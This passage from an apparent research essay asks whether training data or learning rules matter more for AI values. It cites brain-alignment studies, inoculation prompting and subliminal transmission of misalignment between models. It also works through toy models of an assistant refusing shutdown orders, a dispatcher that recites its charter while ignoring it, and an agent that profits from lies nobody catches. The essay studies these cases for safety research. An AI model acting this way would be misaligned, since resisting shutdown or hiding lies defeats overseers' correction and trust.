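| What differed | Networks compared | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Inception-V1 and NASNet-L | 50.4% and 51.7% |
| Objective | ResNet-50 with two different loss functions | 45.8% and 52.8% |
| Data | One vision transformer, trained on ImageNet-1K or the larger ImageNet-21K | 38.3% and 44.6% |

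Architecture hardly mattered, even though NASNet-L is much better than Inception-V1 at classifying images. The data and the objective each changed the result by six or seven points, so the study gives no reason to rank data above the objective.

The effect of data was also uneven. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation to each network's activity to bring it closer to human judgements. Afterwards, the transformer in the table still gained six points from the larger dataset, but a bigger transformer gained nothing (51.4% and 51.3%). Networks trained on EcoSet, a dataset designed to be closer to human experience, agreed with people less than those trained on ImageNet did. The networks came ready-made from many sources, so the researchers compared matched subsets.

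Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) avoided that problem in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* by training over 600 networks themselves. They compared the networks with recordings from four visual areas of the primate brain and with primates' mistakes in recognising objects. Adding images improved the match more than adding parameters did. They estimated that the best use of ten times the compute is about five times as much data and a network only twice as large. The kind of data mattered too, since training on handwritten digits barely improved the match.

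Networks whose architecture had more built-in structure matched the brain better when trained on few images, but the gap narrowed as the number of images grew. The learning rule might also matter more when many different solutions fit the training data, but Gokce and Schrimpf did not test this.

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images, varying the model's size, the length of training and the type of image. They then tested how well a weighted sum of the network's activity predicted the brain activity of people looking at the same pictures. Training raised the average correlation for the largest model from 0.03 to 0.09. Among four smaller versions, increasing the size from 21 million parameters to 1.1 billion raised the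 correlation only from 0.096 to 0.107.

To test the effect of image type, Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of one network on 10 million images each: everyday photographs, satellite pictures, or microscope pictures of cells. The copy trained on everyday photographs predicted brain activity significantly better than the others, in both early visual areas and the prefrontal cortex. But even training on pictures of cells made the network more brain-like than before, so some of what networks learn does not depend on the subject of the images.

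The DINOv3 experiment covers one family of networks and one objective. None of the three studies was designed to compare learning rules. They support the view that data matter a great deal, usually more than size, but comparing the effect of data with that of the learning rule requires an experiment that changes the rule.

### Four learning rules compared with human brain scans

In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) trained copies of one small image network with four learning rules: backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and a rule based on spike timing. The training set for each copy was 8,000 images, each 32 pixels wide, and each rule was run with five random seeds. An untrained copy served as the baseline.

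The comparison with the brain used scans of three people looking at 720 pictures. For every pair of pictures, Leutenegger calculated how much the network's responses differed and how much the brain area's responses differed. The score is the rank correlation between these two lists of differences. It would be 1 if the pairs were in the same order in both lists.

A follow-up, *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026), retrained the networks and showed them the pictures at several sizes. The table combines its scores for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, with the original study's scores for LOC, a later area that responds to objects:

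| Learning rule | Images classified correctly | V1, pictures at 32 pixels | V1, pictures at 224 pixels | LOC, pictures at 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.046 | 0.023 | 0.008 |
| Spike timing | 57.4% | 0.042 | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| None (untrained) | 10.0% | 0.045 | 0.053 | −0.003 |

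With large pictures, the untrained network resembled V1 more than any trained network did, which led Leutenegger to conclude that architecture mattered more in V1 than the learning rule. With pictures of the size used in training, the untrained network's lead over backpropagation disappeared. In LOC, no two learning rules differed significantly. In IT, a later area, no two conditions could be distinguished.

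All these scores are tiny, partly because the scans are noisy. One person's brain activity, compared with the average of the other two people's, scored only 0.051 in V1. A single brightness value for each picture scored 0.054, as high as the best network.

Later work overturned much of the V1 ranking. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) found that the untrained network's lead depended on how the researcher had normalised the scans. Each point in a scan has its own typical level of response. If that pattern stays in the data, the score mostly reflects how strongly each picture drives the whole area, which in V1 follows the picture's contrast. Leutenegger predicted that leaving the pattern in would create the same false lead in a second dataset, and it did so in all eight people. Removing the effect of response strength reduced the lead from 0.116 to −0.009.

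The same paper also fitted a regression from each network's activity to each point in V1, a method this problem does not affect. On this measure, backpropagation beat the untrained network in both datasets, and beat the other three rules in the one dataset where Leutenegger tested them. It scored between 0.064 and 0.088 there, depending on how much spatial detail the regression used, and every other rule scored at least 0.018 lower. A simple measure of brightness and contrast still did better than any of the networks.

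A separate study of how the scores change during training, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026), originally reported that local rules such as predictive coding preserve a network's resemblance to V1 better than backpropagation does. Leutenegger withdrew that claim after finding a software bug that had affected only the predictive-coding and spike-timing networks. After the fix, predictive coding lost more of the resemblance than backpropagation did. Leutenegger also notes in the correction that predictive coding had changed the first layer's weights by only about 2% and had not updated the third layer at all, so the experiment barely tested predictive coding.

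Even the surviving results do not isolate the effect of the learning rule. Networks trained with different rules reached very different accuracies, so a low brain score may only mean that a network learned less. Backpropagation trained the image-processing layers to classify pictures, but predictive coding and spike timing did not, so the objective changed along with the rule. Every network also saw the same kind of images, so the experiment cannot compare the effect of the data with the effect of the rule.

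The claim that data explain *most* of the differences in representations is unproven, because researchers have varied the data and the learning rule separately, on scales that nobody can convert into each other. The best-supported conclusion is that data and objective have large effects among networks trained by backpropagation.

### Similarity to the visual cortex does not measure values

Even if the representational evidence were much stronger, it would still be about how networks sort pictures of objects. A network can sort pictures as people do without being disposed to be honest or to accept being shut down.

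A small example shows why representations do not determine values. Two assistants each have a hidden unit h, which is 1 when the operator orders a shutdown and 0 otherwise. The first complies with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−3h)) and the second with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(3h)), so they differ only in the sign of one weight. When the order comes, the first complies 95% of the time and the second 5% of the time. Their hidden activity is identical, so every method in the studies above would score them as equally human-like if applied to the hidden layer.

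Larger networks show milder versions of the same gap. As Gokce and Schrimpf added compute, their networks' match to brain recordings levelled off at 0.48 of the maximum, while the match to prim behaviour kept improving. One of the networks Muttenthaler and colleagues tested, a version of CLIP trained on captioned pictures, agreed with people 46.7% of the time before the linear transformation and 60.6% after it. The network already held much of the information that people use but weighted it differently. Baines and colleagues' altered dispatcher, a language model, could still recite and endorse its charter after it had mostly stopped following it.

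A model's representations limit what it can value. For example, a model with no concept of deception can't have avoiding deception as a goal. But a model with the concept may adopt that goal, ignore the concept, or use it to deceive more skilfully.

A supporter of data-centric work could cite experiments that measure behaviour rather than representations. Tice and colleagues changed only the training text about AI and saw large differences in how often models chose misaligned options, though in OpenAI's test, similar documents had little lasting effect after reasoning training. These experiments are better evidence about values than brain scans are. They show that data can have a large effect when the learning rule stays the same, but not how large an effect changing the rule would have.

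### Which learning rules count

If every developer keeps using today's versions of gradient descent, the third premise is probably true but uninformative. It is also plausible for rules that closely approximate the gradient, such as equilibrium propagation. It is most doubtful for rules that depart from the gradient or, like exponentiated gradient, use it differently. Nobody knows how often such rules would give a large model different values.

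In two recent findings about language models, the visible content of the training data did not predict what the model learned. These findings might seem to help answer whether training data outweighs the learning rule.

### Inoculation prompting

Fine-tuning a model on examples of bad behaviour usually teaches it to behave badly. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) kept the bad responses but added a request for the bad behaviour to each training prompt. When tested without the request, the model showed much less of the bad behaviour than a model trained on the unmodified examples. In one demonstration, every training response was in Spanish and in capital letters. With a request to speak Spanish added to the training prompts, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English when tested without the request.

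They suggest that the instruction makes the response less surprising, which leaves the model with less reason to change its general behaviour. The shutdown network can illustrate this if it gets a second weight, v, which counts only when the prompt tells the assistant to refuse. Let s be 1 when that instruction is present and 0 when it isn't:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w + vs)))

Suppose earlier training has left w at 0 and v at −3, so the assistant complies with shutdown orders half the time by default and about 5% of the time when told to refuse. A developer fine-tunes it on dialogues that all end in "refused", and stops when p reaches 0.05. If the training prompts omit the instruction to refuse, w has to fall to about −2.94, and the assistant then refuses 95% of shutdown orders. If every training prompt includes the instruction, p is already below 0.05, so w stays at 0 and the assistant still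 complies half the time when the instruction is removed.

The learning rule and the responses are the same in both cases, and only the prompt differs. The prompt is part of the training data, so inoculation prompting is evidence for the power of data. It also shows that a curator who scored only the responses would miss the difference that mattered.

The starting weights matter as well, because a sentence added to the data works as an inoculation through what the model learned in earlier training. If v had started at 0, the network would not yet have been able to follow the instruction. Gradient descent would have lowered w and v together to about −1.47 each, and the assistant would have complied with only 19% of shutdown orders afterwards.

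### Subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on what remained. The student became fond of owls too. Misalignment could pass from teacher to student in the same way, and code or written reasoning could also transmit traits. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

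A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the table of how much each output on the number task changes when each weight changes. For a small δ, the teacher's outputs on that task differ from the starting model's by about Jδ. A student that begins at the same starting point and takes one gradient step towards those outputs changes its weights by

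ηJᵀJδ

The dot product of this change with δ shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction. It equals η times the squared length of Jδ, which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, whatever the trait is. This guarantee doesn't apply to a student with a different starting point, because that student has a different error to correct.

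For example, suppose the earlier model that adds two weighted inputs starts with weights (0.1, 0.4), and the trait is its output on the input (1, 0). Training the teacher to raise the trait to 0.7 changes only the first weight, giving (0.7, 0.4). The teacher now outputs 1.1 on (1, 1), an apparently unrelated input.

A student with the original weights outputs 0.5 on (1, 1). To match the teacher, gradient descent raises both weights by 0.3. This raises the student's trait from 0.1 to 0.4, although its training data did not include the input (1, 0). Another student, which starts at (0.5, 1.0), outputs 1.5. This is higher than the teacher's output, so gradient descent lowers both weights by 0.2, and the student's trait drops from 0.5 to 0.3, away from the teacher's.

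Subliminal learning is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the view that training data matters more than the learning rule. The teacher model's numbers cause the change in the student, but their effect depends on the student's initial weights, and nobody could find the trait by reading the numbers. Removing bad content would not protect a developer who trains a model on the output of a related, misaligned model. Recording which model wrote each document would be more useful.

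Neither experiment tested a brain-inspired rule. Tan and colleagues changed the prompts, Cloud and colleagues changed the teacher and the base model, and both used ordinary gradient-based fine-tuning. The toy model suggests that the rule could matter. If the student with the original weights learned by exponentiated gradient, matching the teacher would multiply both its weights by 2.2, and the trait would rise to 0.22 instead of 0.4. This is a reason to investigate the rule, but a two-weight model can't show how much of a trait would pass between large models.

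### When the model writes its own training data

Reinforcement learning makes the comparison even harder. Suppose two copies of the shutdown network start at p = 0.5 and learn from the same reward by different rules. After one update, the first copy has p = 0.52 and the second has p = 0.48. From then on, the copies write different sentences and train on them, so the gap may grow.

The learning rule produced the later difference, though most of its effect may have come through the sentences. Someone who examined only the sentences would therefore credit the data, while someone who knew only that the rules differed would credit the rule. Both would be partly right, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between the data and the rule.

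Researchers can still separate the effect of how a learning rule uses experience from the effect of the experience it leads a model to generate. They could save every sentence and reward that one copy of the model learned from under the first rule, then train another copy on that record with the second rule. Any remaining difference between the copies would come from how the rules use the same experience. If the difference is larger when each copy learns from its own sentences, the increase would come from the different experience each rule leads to. The record suits the model that wrote it better than a model that has drifted away from it, so researchers should also repeat the test with the rules swapped.

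### The larger effect is not always the better investment

To divide effort between training data and learning rules, a funder needs to know how much behaviour would improve with additional work on each, not only which has the larger effect. That improvement depends on how much each factor can change behaviour, how reliably developers can steer the change, and how much more they would learn from further research.

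A factor can have a large effect on a model's behavior without giving developers much control over it. If retraining with a new random seed changed a model's compliance by 20 points, for example, a developer could do little with that effect except train several models and keep the best. The same is currently true of the learning rule. Theory predicts some differences between rules in simple models, but nobody can name a rule that makes a language model more honest.

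Control over data is better, but inconsistent. Replacing a few examples redirected Baines and colleagues' model, and inoculation prompting needs only an added instruction, but the false biology documents sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. Subliminal learning is the worst case because it has a real effect that people can't predict by reading the data.

Even if the choice of dataset affects safety more than the choice of learning rule, further spending on data won't necessarily achieve more. Suppose, using invented figures, that the dataset can move a safety score by 50 points and the learning rule by 6. If developers have already found most of the good datasets, spending another million dollars on data might raise the score by half a point. Spending the same sum on a neglected learning rule might raise it by a full point, or not at all if the rule never becomes practical.

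Comparing effect sizes alone understates the current case for funding data-centric methods. Developers can already use the results, experiments are cheap, and large questions remain about which documents work and why they sometimes fail. A funder could accept this case without believing that training data explain most of a model's values. The case would weaken if researchers answered those questions or if commercial developers began paying for that work.

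### An experiment that could decide the matter

The missing evidence is a factorial experiment. It would extend the two-rule version of Baines and colleagues' charter experiment by varying the data and the objective as well, with a model for every combination. One version could look like this:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Data | Documents about following the charter; documents about seeking profit; charter documents followed by a few examples that favour the cheaper crew |
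| Objective | Imitate example decisions; earn reward for decisions |
| Learning rule | Ordinary gradient descent; a multiplicative rule; direct feedback alignment |

With five random seeds for each of the 18 combinations, the experiment needs 90 training runs. The researchers would score each model on value generalisation, meaning how often it acts on the intended value in situations its training did not cover. The tests should include charter clauses that no example demonstrated, a language absent from fine-tuning, and longer tasks in which following the charter reduces the model's reward. They should score the model's statements about its values separately from its behaviour.

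The analysis has to allow for interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose the experiment had only two datasets and two rules, and gave these invented rates of following the charter:

| Data | Gradient descent | Multiplicative rule |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that fit both motives | 70% | 40% |
| Examples that settle which motive is right | 90% | 90% |

Data account for about 73% of the variance here, the learning rule for 13%, and their interaction for another 13%, so data dominate by the usual definition. But the rule makes a difference of 30 points when the examples are ambiguous and none when they are clear, which the 73% figure alone doesn't show. The practical lesson is to write clearer examples wherever possible and focus on the rule where the examples remain ambiguous.

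This experiment needs the same precautions as the two-rule test, including equal accuracy on ordinary cases and a comparison with ordinary changes such as a different step size. Without equal accuracy, it would have the same problem as Leutenegger's experiment, in which some networks had simply learned less. The researchers should also put equal effort into tuning each rule, and choose the datasets and rules in advance to represent what developers might use.

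At the price per token of Tice and colleagues' runs, training 90 copies of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens each would cost less than $7,000, so processor time would not be the main obstacle. But these models would start with weights produced by gradient descent, which might hide much of another rule's effect. Training 90 models of 500 million parameters from scratch on 30 billion tokens each would cost roughly $14,000 at the same rate, though models that small may be too weak to show anything worth calling a value.

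If changing the learning rule had no more effect than changing the seed or step size, even as the models grew, the third premise would be well supported for the rules tested. If the rule mattered only when examples were ambiguous, investing in data would still be good advice, but more of the money should go to finding the ambiguities. Funders should change their minds if a learning rule keeps a model acting on the intended value after a few contrary examples have led an otherwise identical gradient-trained model to abandon it, provided the two models are equally accurate and the result holds over repeated runs.

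## Neuroscience as a hedge against a different kind of AI

The case for working on training data is strongest if future AI systems learn roughly as today's language models do. A funder who doubts they will might fund neuroscience as a hedge.

This hedge works only if five conditions hold. Advanced AI must come from systems that learn more like brains, and data-centric methods must be much less effective on those systems. Neuroscience must supply what is then missing, and do so in time. Finally, the research must not speed up dangerous capabilities more than it helps with safety. A funder could agree that AI is heading for a big change and still decline to fund the hedge, for example because they expect the neuroscience to arrive ten years too late.

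### Will advanced AI learn more like a brain?

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes predicts that developers will go back to reinforcement-learning agents, which made the news in the 2010s by learning to play Atari games and Go. He says Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the reinforcement-learning researchers Richard Sutton and David Silver share this view.

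Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain, which is the only known example of general intelligence and which he considers a reinforcement-learning agent in a broad sense. He argues that a person can learn to drive with little instruction and a week of practice, whereas self-driving cars have taken dozens of experts, 15 years and billions of dollars. Readers of the essay objected that a learner driver already has years of experience with the physical world, and that engineers have spent a century adapting cars and roads to human abilities.

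The people Byrnes names don't all want to copy the brain. Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson" is that simple, general methods with a lot of compute and data beat hand-crafted details, including those borrowed from neuroscience. LeCun's proposed system would learn by predicting abstract representations of future states of the world instead of words or pixels. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) proposes adding actions and episodic memory to AI, and lists Sutton's and LeCun's designs as similar to its own. Developers could build agents like these with backpropagation on ordinary processors, so the prediction gives no particular support to biologically plausible learning rules.

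Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, report the conclusions of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025. They don't expect larger models to fix three weaknesses of current AI: it handles the physical world badly, mostly stops learning when training ends, and uses too much energy and data. They say their research will be needed whether the present approach stalls "in three years or in fifteen", but don't predict when it will.

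Language models have since kept improving on tasks that sceptics might have expected to stop them. METR, which tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in terms of the time a skilled human needs, for a model to complete it 50% of the time. That length was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar environments that people can solve in full, the best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. By September, the best score on the standard set-up was 62.7%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

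Other results are less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes sets a much harder test, in which an AI must found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. This would take several years, far longer than even a task that takes a person 16 hours. He thinks language models fall "wildly, comically short" of this.

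The forecasts vary widely. Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AI in 5 to 25 years (2031 to 2051), but adds that it could come sooner or later. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, published in the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026, quotes LeCun calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

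Of these forecasts, only Byrnes's is specifically about brain-like AI, and a system built from language models could fulfill the others. If language models reach the forecast capabilities first, neuroscience may have little chance to help. An automated researcher could also invent the next kind of AI sooner, which would leave less time to prepare for it.

The shift to brain-like learning may be gradual. A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay points out that reinforcement learning already plays a growing part in training language models. If such a model also kept updating its weights as it worked, it would have much of what Byrnes means by brain-like learning. The record up to late 2026 is good evidence that language models won't stall soon, but weaker evidence that developers will never add continual learning to them.

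### Training data in a system that keeps learning

Developers who curate a language model's training data can usually expect its weights to stay fixed after release, whereas a brain-like system would keep learning. Byrnes says its programmers could choose its "childhood environment" but not the world it would later work in, much as parents have less influence on a child's behaviour once the child moves to a distant city. He suggests that developers who want the system to stay aligned for a long time "should mostly forget about the childhood environment".

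The one-weight shutdown network illustrates how later experience could undo early training. Suppose it complies with probability p₀ at release, and each shutdown order it then receives moves p a small fraction a of the way towards f, the rate of compliance that the outside world encourages. After n orders,

pₙ = f + (p₀ − f)(1 − a)ⁿ

With f = 0.4 and a = 0.001, a network that starts at 0.95 falls to 0.60 after 1,000 orders and is close to 0.40 after 5,000. A network that starts at 0.05 ends up at almost the same value, so the developer's curation only delays this result.

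But the delay could be long. At one shutdown order a week, the network would need 19 years to receive 1,000. The data people choose for early training could therefore matter most for rare situations, as long as learning about other things doesn't change the same weights. An agent also influences its own later experience, so one that starts out honest might choose work and company that reward honesty.

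Byrnes has a second reason for expecting training data to matter less. Language models get most of their abilities by imitating text, so training on text about helpful behaviour can directly make them helpful. He calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and thinks it has no equivalent in the brain. A brain-like agent that read about a loyal AI would learn what loyalty is, but it would become loyal only if its reward function favoured loyalty. He gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing agent, which would produce random outputs forever if its reward were always zero.

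The commenter on his earlier essay thinks the difference is smaller, arguing that pretraining gives a language model many potential behaviours and reinforcement learning selects among them, so reward is already responsible for much of the model's alignment. Results from language models fit this view fairly well. Baines and colleagues' dispatcher mostly abandoned its charter after a few examples rewarded a different motive, while the effects of Anthropic's constitutional training lasted through reinforcement learning that pushed in the same direction.

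Training-data attribution would be harder because influence functions trace behaviour to a fixed set of examples after training has finished, while an agent that learned continually would have a new training set every day. Data-centric methods in general would be much less useful in a brain-like system, mainly where they shape values through text. They could still help build the reward function. If developers trained a reward model on human ratings, better ratings would give the agent a better objective for as long as it operated.

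### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

It matters which part of the brain a funder pays to study. Byrnes's theory divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts with little useful knowledge and learns a model of the world. He estimates that about 96% of the brain learns from scratch. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, produces innate reactions and rewards.

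The steering subsystem is too simple to represent most of what people care about. In his *Asterisk* essay, Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who supports Byrnes's theory, gives the example of making an embarrassing mistake in front of a scientist he admires. Evolution could not have produced an innate circuit that recognises scientists, yet the mistake still triggers shame. Byrnes proposes that parts of the learning subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors, connect learned concepts to innate reactions by predicting what the steering subsystem is about to do.

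A simple model can show how this would work. A child flinches at loud noises, and s is 1 when the steering subsystem triggers a flinch and 0 otherwise. An assessor predicts s by adding up two inputs from the learning subsystem, c₁ for "pin touching a balloon" and c₂ for "red balloon":

a = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂

After each event, it corrects its weights in proportion to its mistake:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(s − a)cᵢ

Both weights start at zero, and η is 0.5. When a pin bursts a red balloon, both weights rise to 0.5. The child next sees a red balloon without a pin and hears no bang, so the weight for "red balloon" falls to 0.25. If these two events keep alternating, the weights approach 1 for the pin and 0 for the red balloon. The child then tenses up before the bang, and perhaps even at the thought of a pin and a balloon. A concept that the steering subsystem can't represent now triggers an innate reaction to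 noise.

Byrnes thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of these assessors, and that friendship and a sense of justice come from the same kind of process. If so, researchers could look for the innate signals that help make people compassionate, then give an AI similar ones.

Marblestone's essay cites several findings that fit the theory. A 2023 study found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types, and the theory requires a lot of innate detail in these regions. Other researchers have found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that control loneliness and mating. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send different signals to different parts of a learning centre.

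None of this shows that Thought Assessors exist as Byrnes describes them, and Marblestone says the biology and the algorithms still need working out. Byrnes also acknowledges that some researchers, including psychologist Steven Pinker and cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, disagree that the cortex learns from scratch. If evolution built social knowledge into the cortex as well, copying the steering subsystem would leave out part of what makes people cooperative.

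### Training signals or learning mechanisms?

Marblestone thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but not training signals, and he expects neuroscience to contribute more to AI by showing what the brain learns *from* than by showing how its synapses change.

Zador and colleagues think AI is much further from mastering learning than Marblestone suggests. They want AI to have several memory systems that work at different speeds, as the brain does. The hippocampus can store an episode after one or a few exposures, while the cortex slowly picks up patterns across many episodes. They also want signals that control when and how much a network learns, as chemical signals do in the brain.

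For the hedge, though, Marblestone's priority makes more sense, even if Zador and colleagues are right about AI's weaknesses. The hedge is meant for a future in which developers have already found a way to make AI learn like a brain but still have to decide what to reward. Safety researchers would need to understand the learning algorithm well enough to predict what a reward would do, but they wouldn't need a second way to make it work.

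Byrnes therefore calls for a field of *reward function design*. He points out that a long textbook on reinforcement learning may spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He says neuroscientists likewise study how reward changes the brain much more than how the brain calculates reward. He also criticises LeCun, Sutton and Silver for giving too little thought to the goals of the agents they propose.

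One of his examples shows why this is hard. A developer who wants an honest agent might punish it for lying, but can punish only the lies that somebody detects. Suppose the agent gains 1 point for a lie and loses 10 if it is caught. If the chance of getting caught is d, a lie earns 1 − 10d points on average, which is positive whenever d is below 10%. The agent can avoid the penalty by telling the truth or by hiding its lies better.

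Human social instincts might offer a way round this problem, because people sometimes feel guilty about lies that nobody will discover. Byrnes has proposed explanations of how the brain produces compassion and respect for norms, but he says they need far more experimental data. Research on reward function design could also be useful even if language models remain dominant. The commenter on his essay notes that developers already use another language model to turn a constitution into a reward signal, and that few researchers ask how different reward functions would change the result.

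### The other proposals in the NeuroAI roadmap

The roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, revised in 2025, makes eight proposals. One is to infer the brain's loss functions, but none is a new learning rule. Most of the proposals are sorted by three safety aims: *robustness* (coping with unexpected inputs), *specification* (getting a system to do what people mean), and *assurance* (checking that it works as intended).

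Reverse-engineering sensory systems is meant to make AI more robust. Researchers would train a "digital twin", a network that predicts how an animal's neurons respond to images, then study it to learn why animals are hard to fool. The most robust image classifiers on two small-photo benchmarks took about as much compute as GPT-3.5 and still did worse than people. But a brain-like AI with bad goals would also benefit from robust perception. Fine-tuning on brain data might help with specification as well, by teaching a model to process information more as people do, and developers could try it on current AI.

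Embodied digital twins and biophysically detailed models are two proposals for simulating whole animals or people, including whatever makes them safe. Mineault and colleagues say the biophysical route is likely to be many years away and very inefficient.

Better cognitive architectures would scale up mathematical models of human reasoning, partly to make AI easier to check. An evolutionary curriculum would take agents through a series of environments and pass a compressed "genome" from one generation to the next, in the hope of producing something like a domesticated animal. Each would be a different way to build AI, so a funder would be betting that developers will adopt it.

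Neuroscientists' methods for understanding networks could help with assurance for almost any AI. But AI researchers already have some advantages over neuroscientists, because they can read every weight in a network and change any part of its activity.

Inferring loss and reward functions is the proposal closest to what Byrnes thinks would be missing, and a loss function has the advantage of not depending on the hardware. Among other things, Mineault and colleagues would like to copy the way many human rewards shrink as a need is met. An agent that earns a point for every paperclip always gains by making another. With a reward of −½(n − 100)², where n is the number of paperclips, the hundredth adds half a point and the next subtracts half a point. The agent then has no reason to turn the world into paperclips, though it might still go to extremes to protect the hundred it has.

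### Why the brain's objectives are hard to identify

Researchers can look for the brain's objectives by training networks on different tasks and seeing which network's internal activity best matches the brain's. Brain-Score is a public leaderboard for such comparisons. Mineault and colleagues plotted the scores of submitted models on nine sets of recordings from four visual areas and found them roughly flat over about six years. They had to use the order of submission as a stand-in for dates, but a large improvement would still have been visible.

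They suggest that the models may be too similar, the scores too noisy, or the tests too weak to distinguish one objective from another. In language research, for example, a next-word prediction model and a German-to-English translation model were equally good at predicting the brain activity of English speakers listening to podcasts. If such different objectives fit equally well, the fit can't show which one the brain uses. Leutenegger's comparisons of learning rules had a similar problem, because the ranking changed depending on how the scans were normalised.

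The Brain-Score results are about vision, so they say little about rewards such as affection. For those, researchers could start from dopamine neurons, many of which seem to signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In a standard model of learning, this prediction error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, V(s) and V(s′) are the rewards the animal expects from its current and next situations, and γ sets how much the future counts. Rearranging gives

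r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

Suppose a researcher records a prediction error of 0.5 at the end of a task, when V(s′) is 0. The reward was 0.9 if the animal had expected 0.4, but only 0.6 if it had expected 0.1. To infer the reward, the researcher has to know what the animal expected, and any mistake about that carries over to the inferred reward. Real signals are messier, because they differ between brain regions and depend on the animal's needs, and because rewards change over a lifetime.

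*Inverse reinforcement learning* instead uses behaviour to infer the reward that would explain it. Someone who returns a lost wallet might care about its owner, their own reputation or the risk of being seen keeping it, and those motives could lead to very different behaviour in a powerful AI. Mineault and colleagues also say the method works only for fairly small problems, under assumptions that probably don't hold for the brain.

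Songbirds are a more encouraging case. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it, and its dopamine neurons respond to how well each attempt matches. Researchers have traced much of the circuit that makes the comparison. But they can tell what the bird is trying to copy, and nobody has such a clear target for compassion.

Even a correct account of the brain's reward system might not give developers what they want. People fight wars as well as form friendships, and Byrnes notes that researchers have found circuits for aggression in the rodent hypothalamus as readily as circuits for parenting. Mineault and colleagues would copy only the useful parts. Marblestone warns that a reward system that works in people might not work in a superintelligence. Neuroscience is therefore more likely to supply ideas for reward functions than a finished design, and AI researchers would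 have to test those ideas.

### Could the neuroscience arrive in time?

Neuroscientists' ability to record from neurons is growing exponentially, but AI compute is growing much faster. Mineault and colleagues give the doubling times below, and the last column shows how much each would grow if its trend lasted ten years.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded with electrodes | 5.2 years | About 4 times |
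| Neurons recorded by imaging | 1.6 years | About 76 times |
| Compute used for AI | 6–10 months | About 4,000 to 1 million times |

They think enough money and coordination could cut the doubling time for electrodes to two years, which would mean a 32-fold increase in a decade.

Neuroscience only has to produce certain measurements before AI developers need them, and it doesn't have to keep pace with growth in AI compute. The largest recordings Zador and colleagues mention cover up to a million neurons in a mouse, and they put the whole mouse brain at about 70 million. If imaging keeps improving at its current rate, closing that gap would take about ten years.

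Wiring maps might come sooner. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose a five-year, $150 million project to map five mammal brains completely: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. They chose animals with contrasting social instincts so that researchers could compare their reward circuits. They say a mouse map that would once have cost a billion dollars could soon cost about $30 million, and that later maps would cost less because they could reuse the equipment. Both have a stake in this, since Marblestone co-founded the organisation behind E11 Bio, which is developing cheaper mapping methods, and Payne runs E11 Bio.

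In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes wrote that it was "not crazy to hope" for a complete wiring map of a primate brain in the 2020s and of a human brain in the 2030s. A software engineer from the Princeton laboratory that led the mapping of the fruit fly brain replied that even a mouse map within about a decade was somewhat optimistic, and that a primate map might take a few decades. The main bottleneck was that people still had to check the software's tracing of each neuron by hand.

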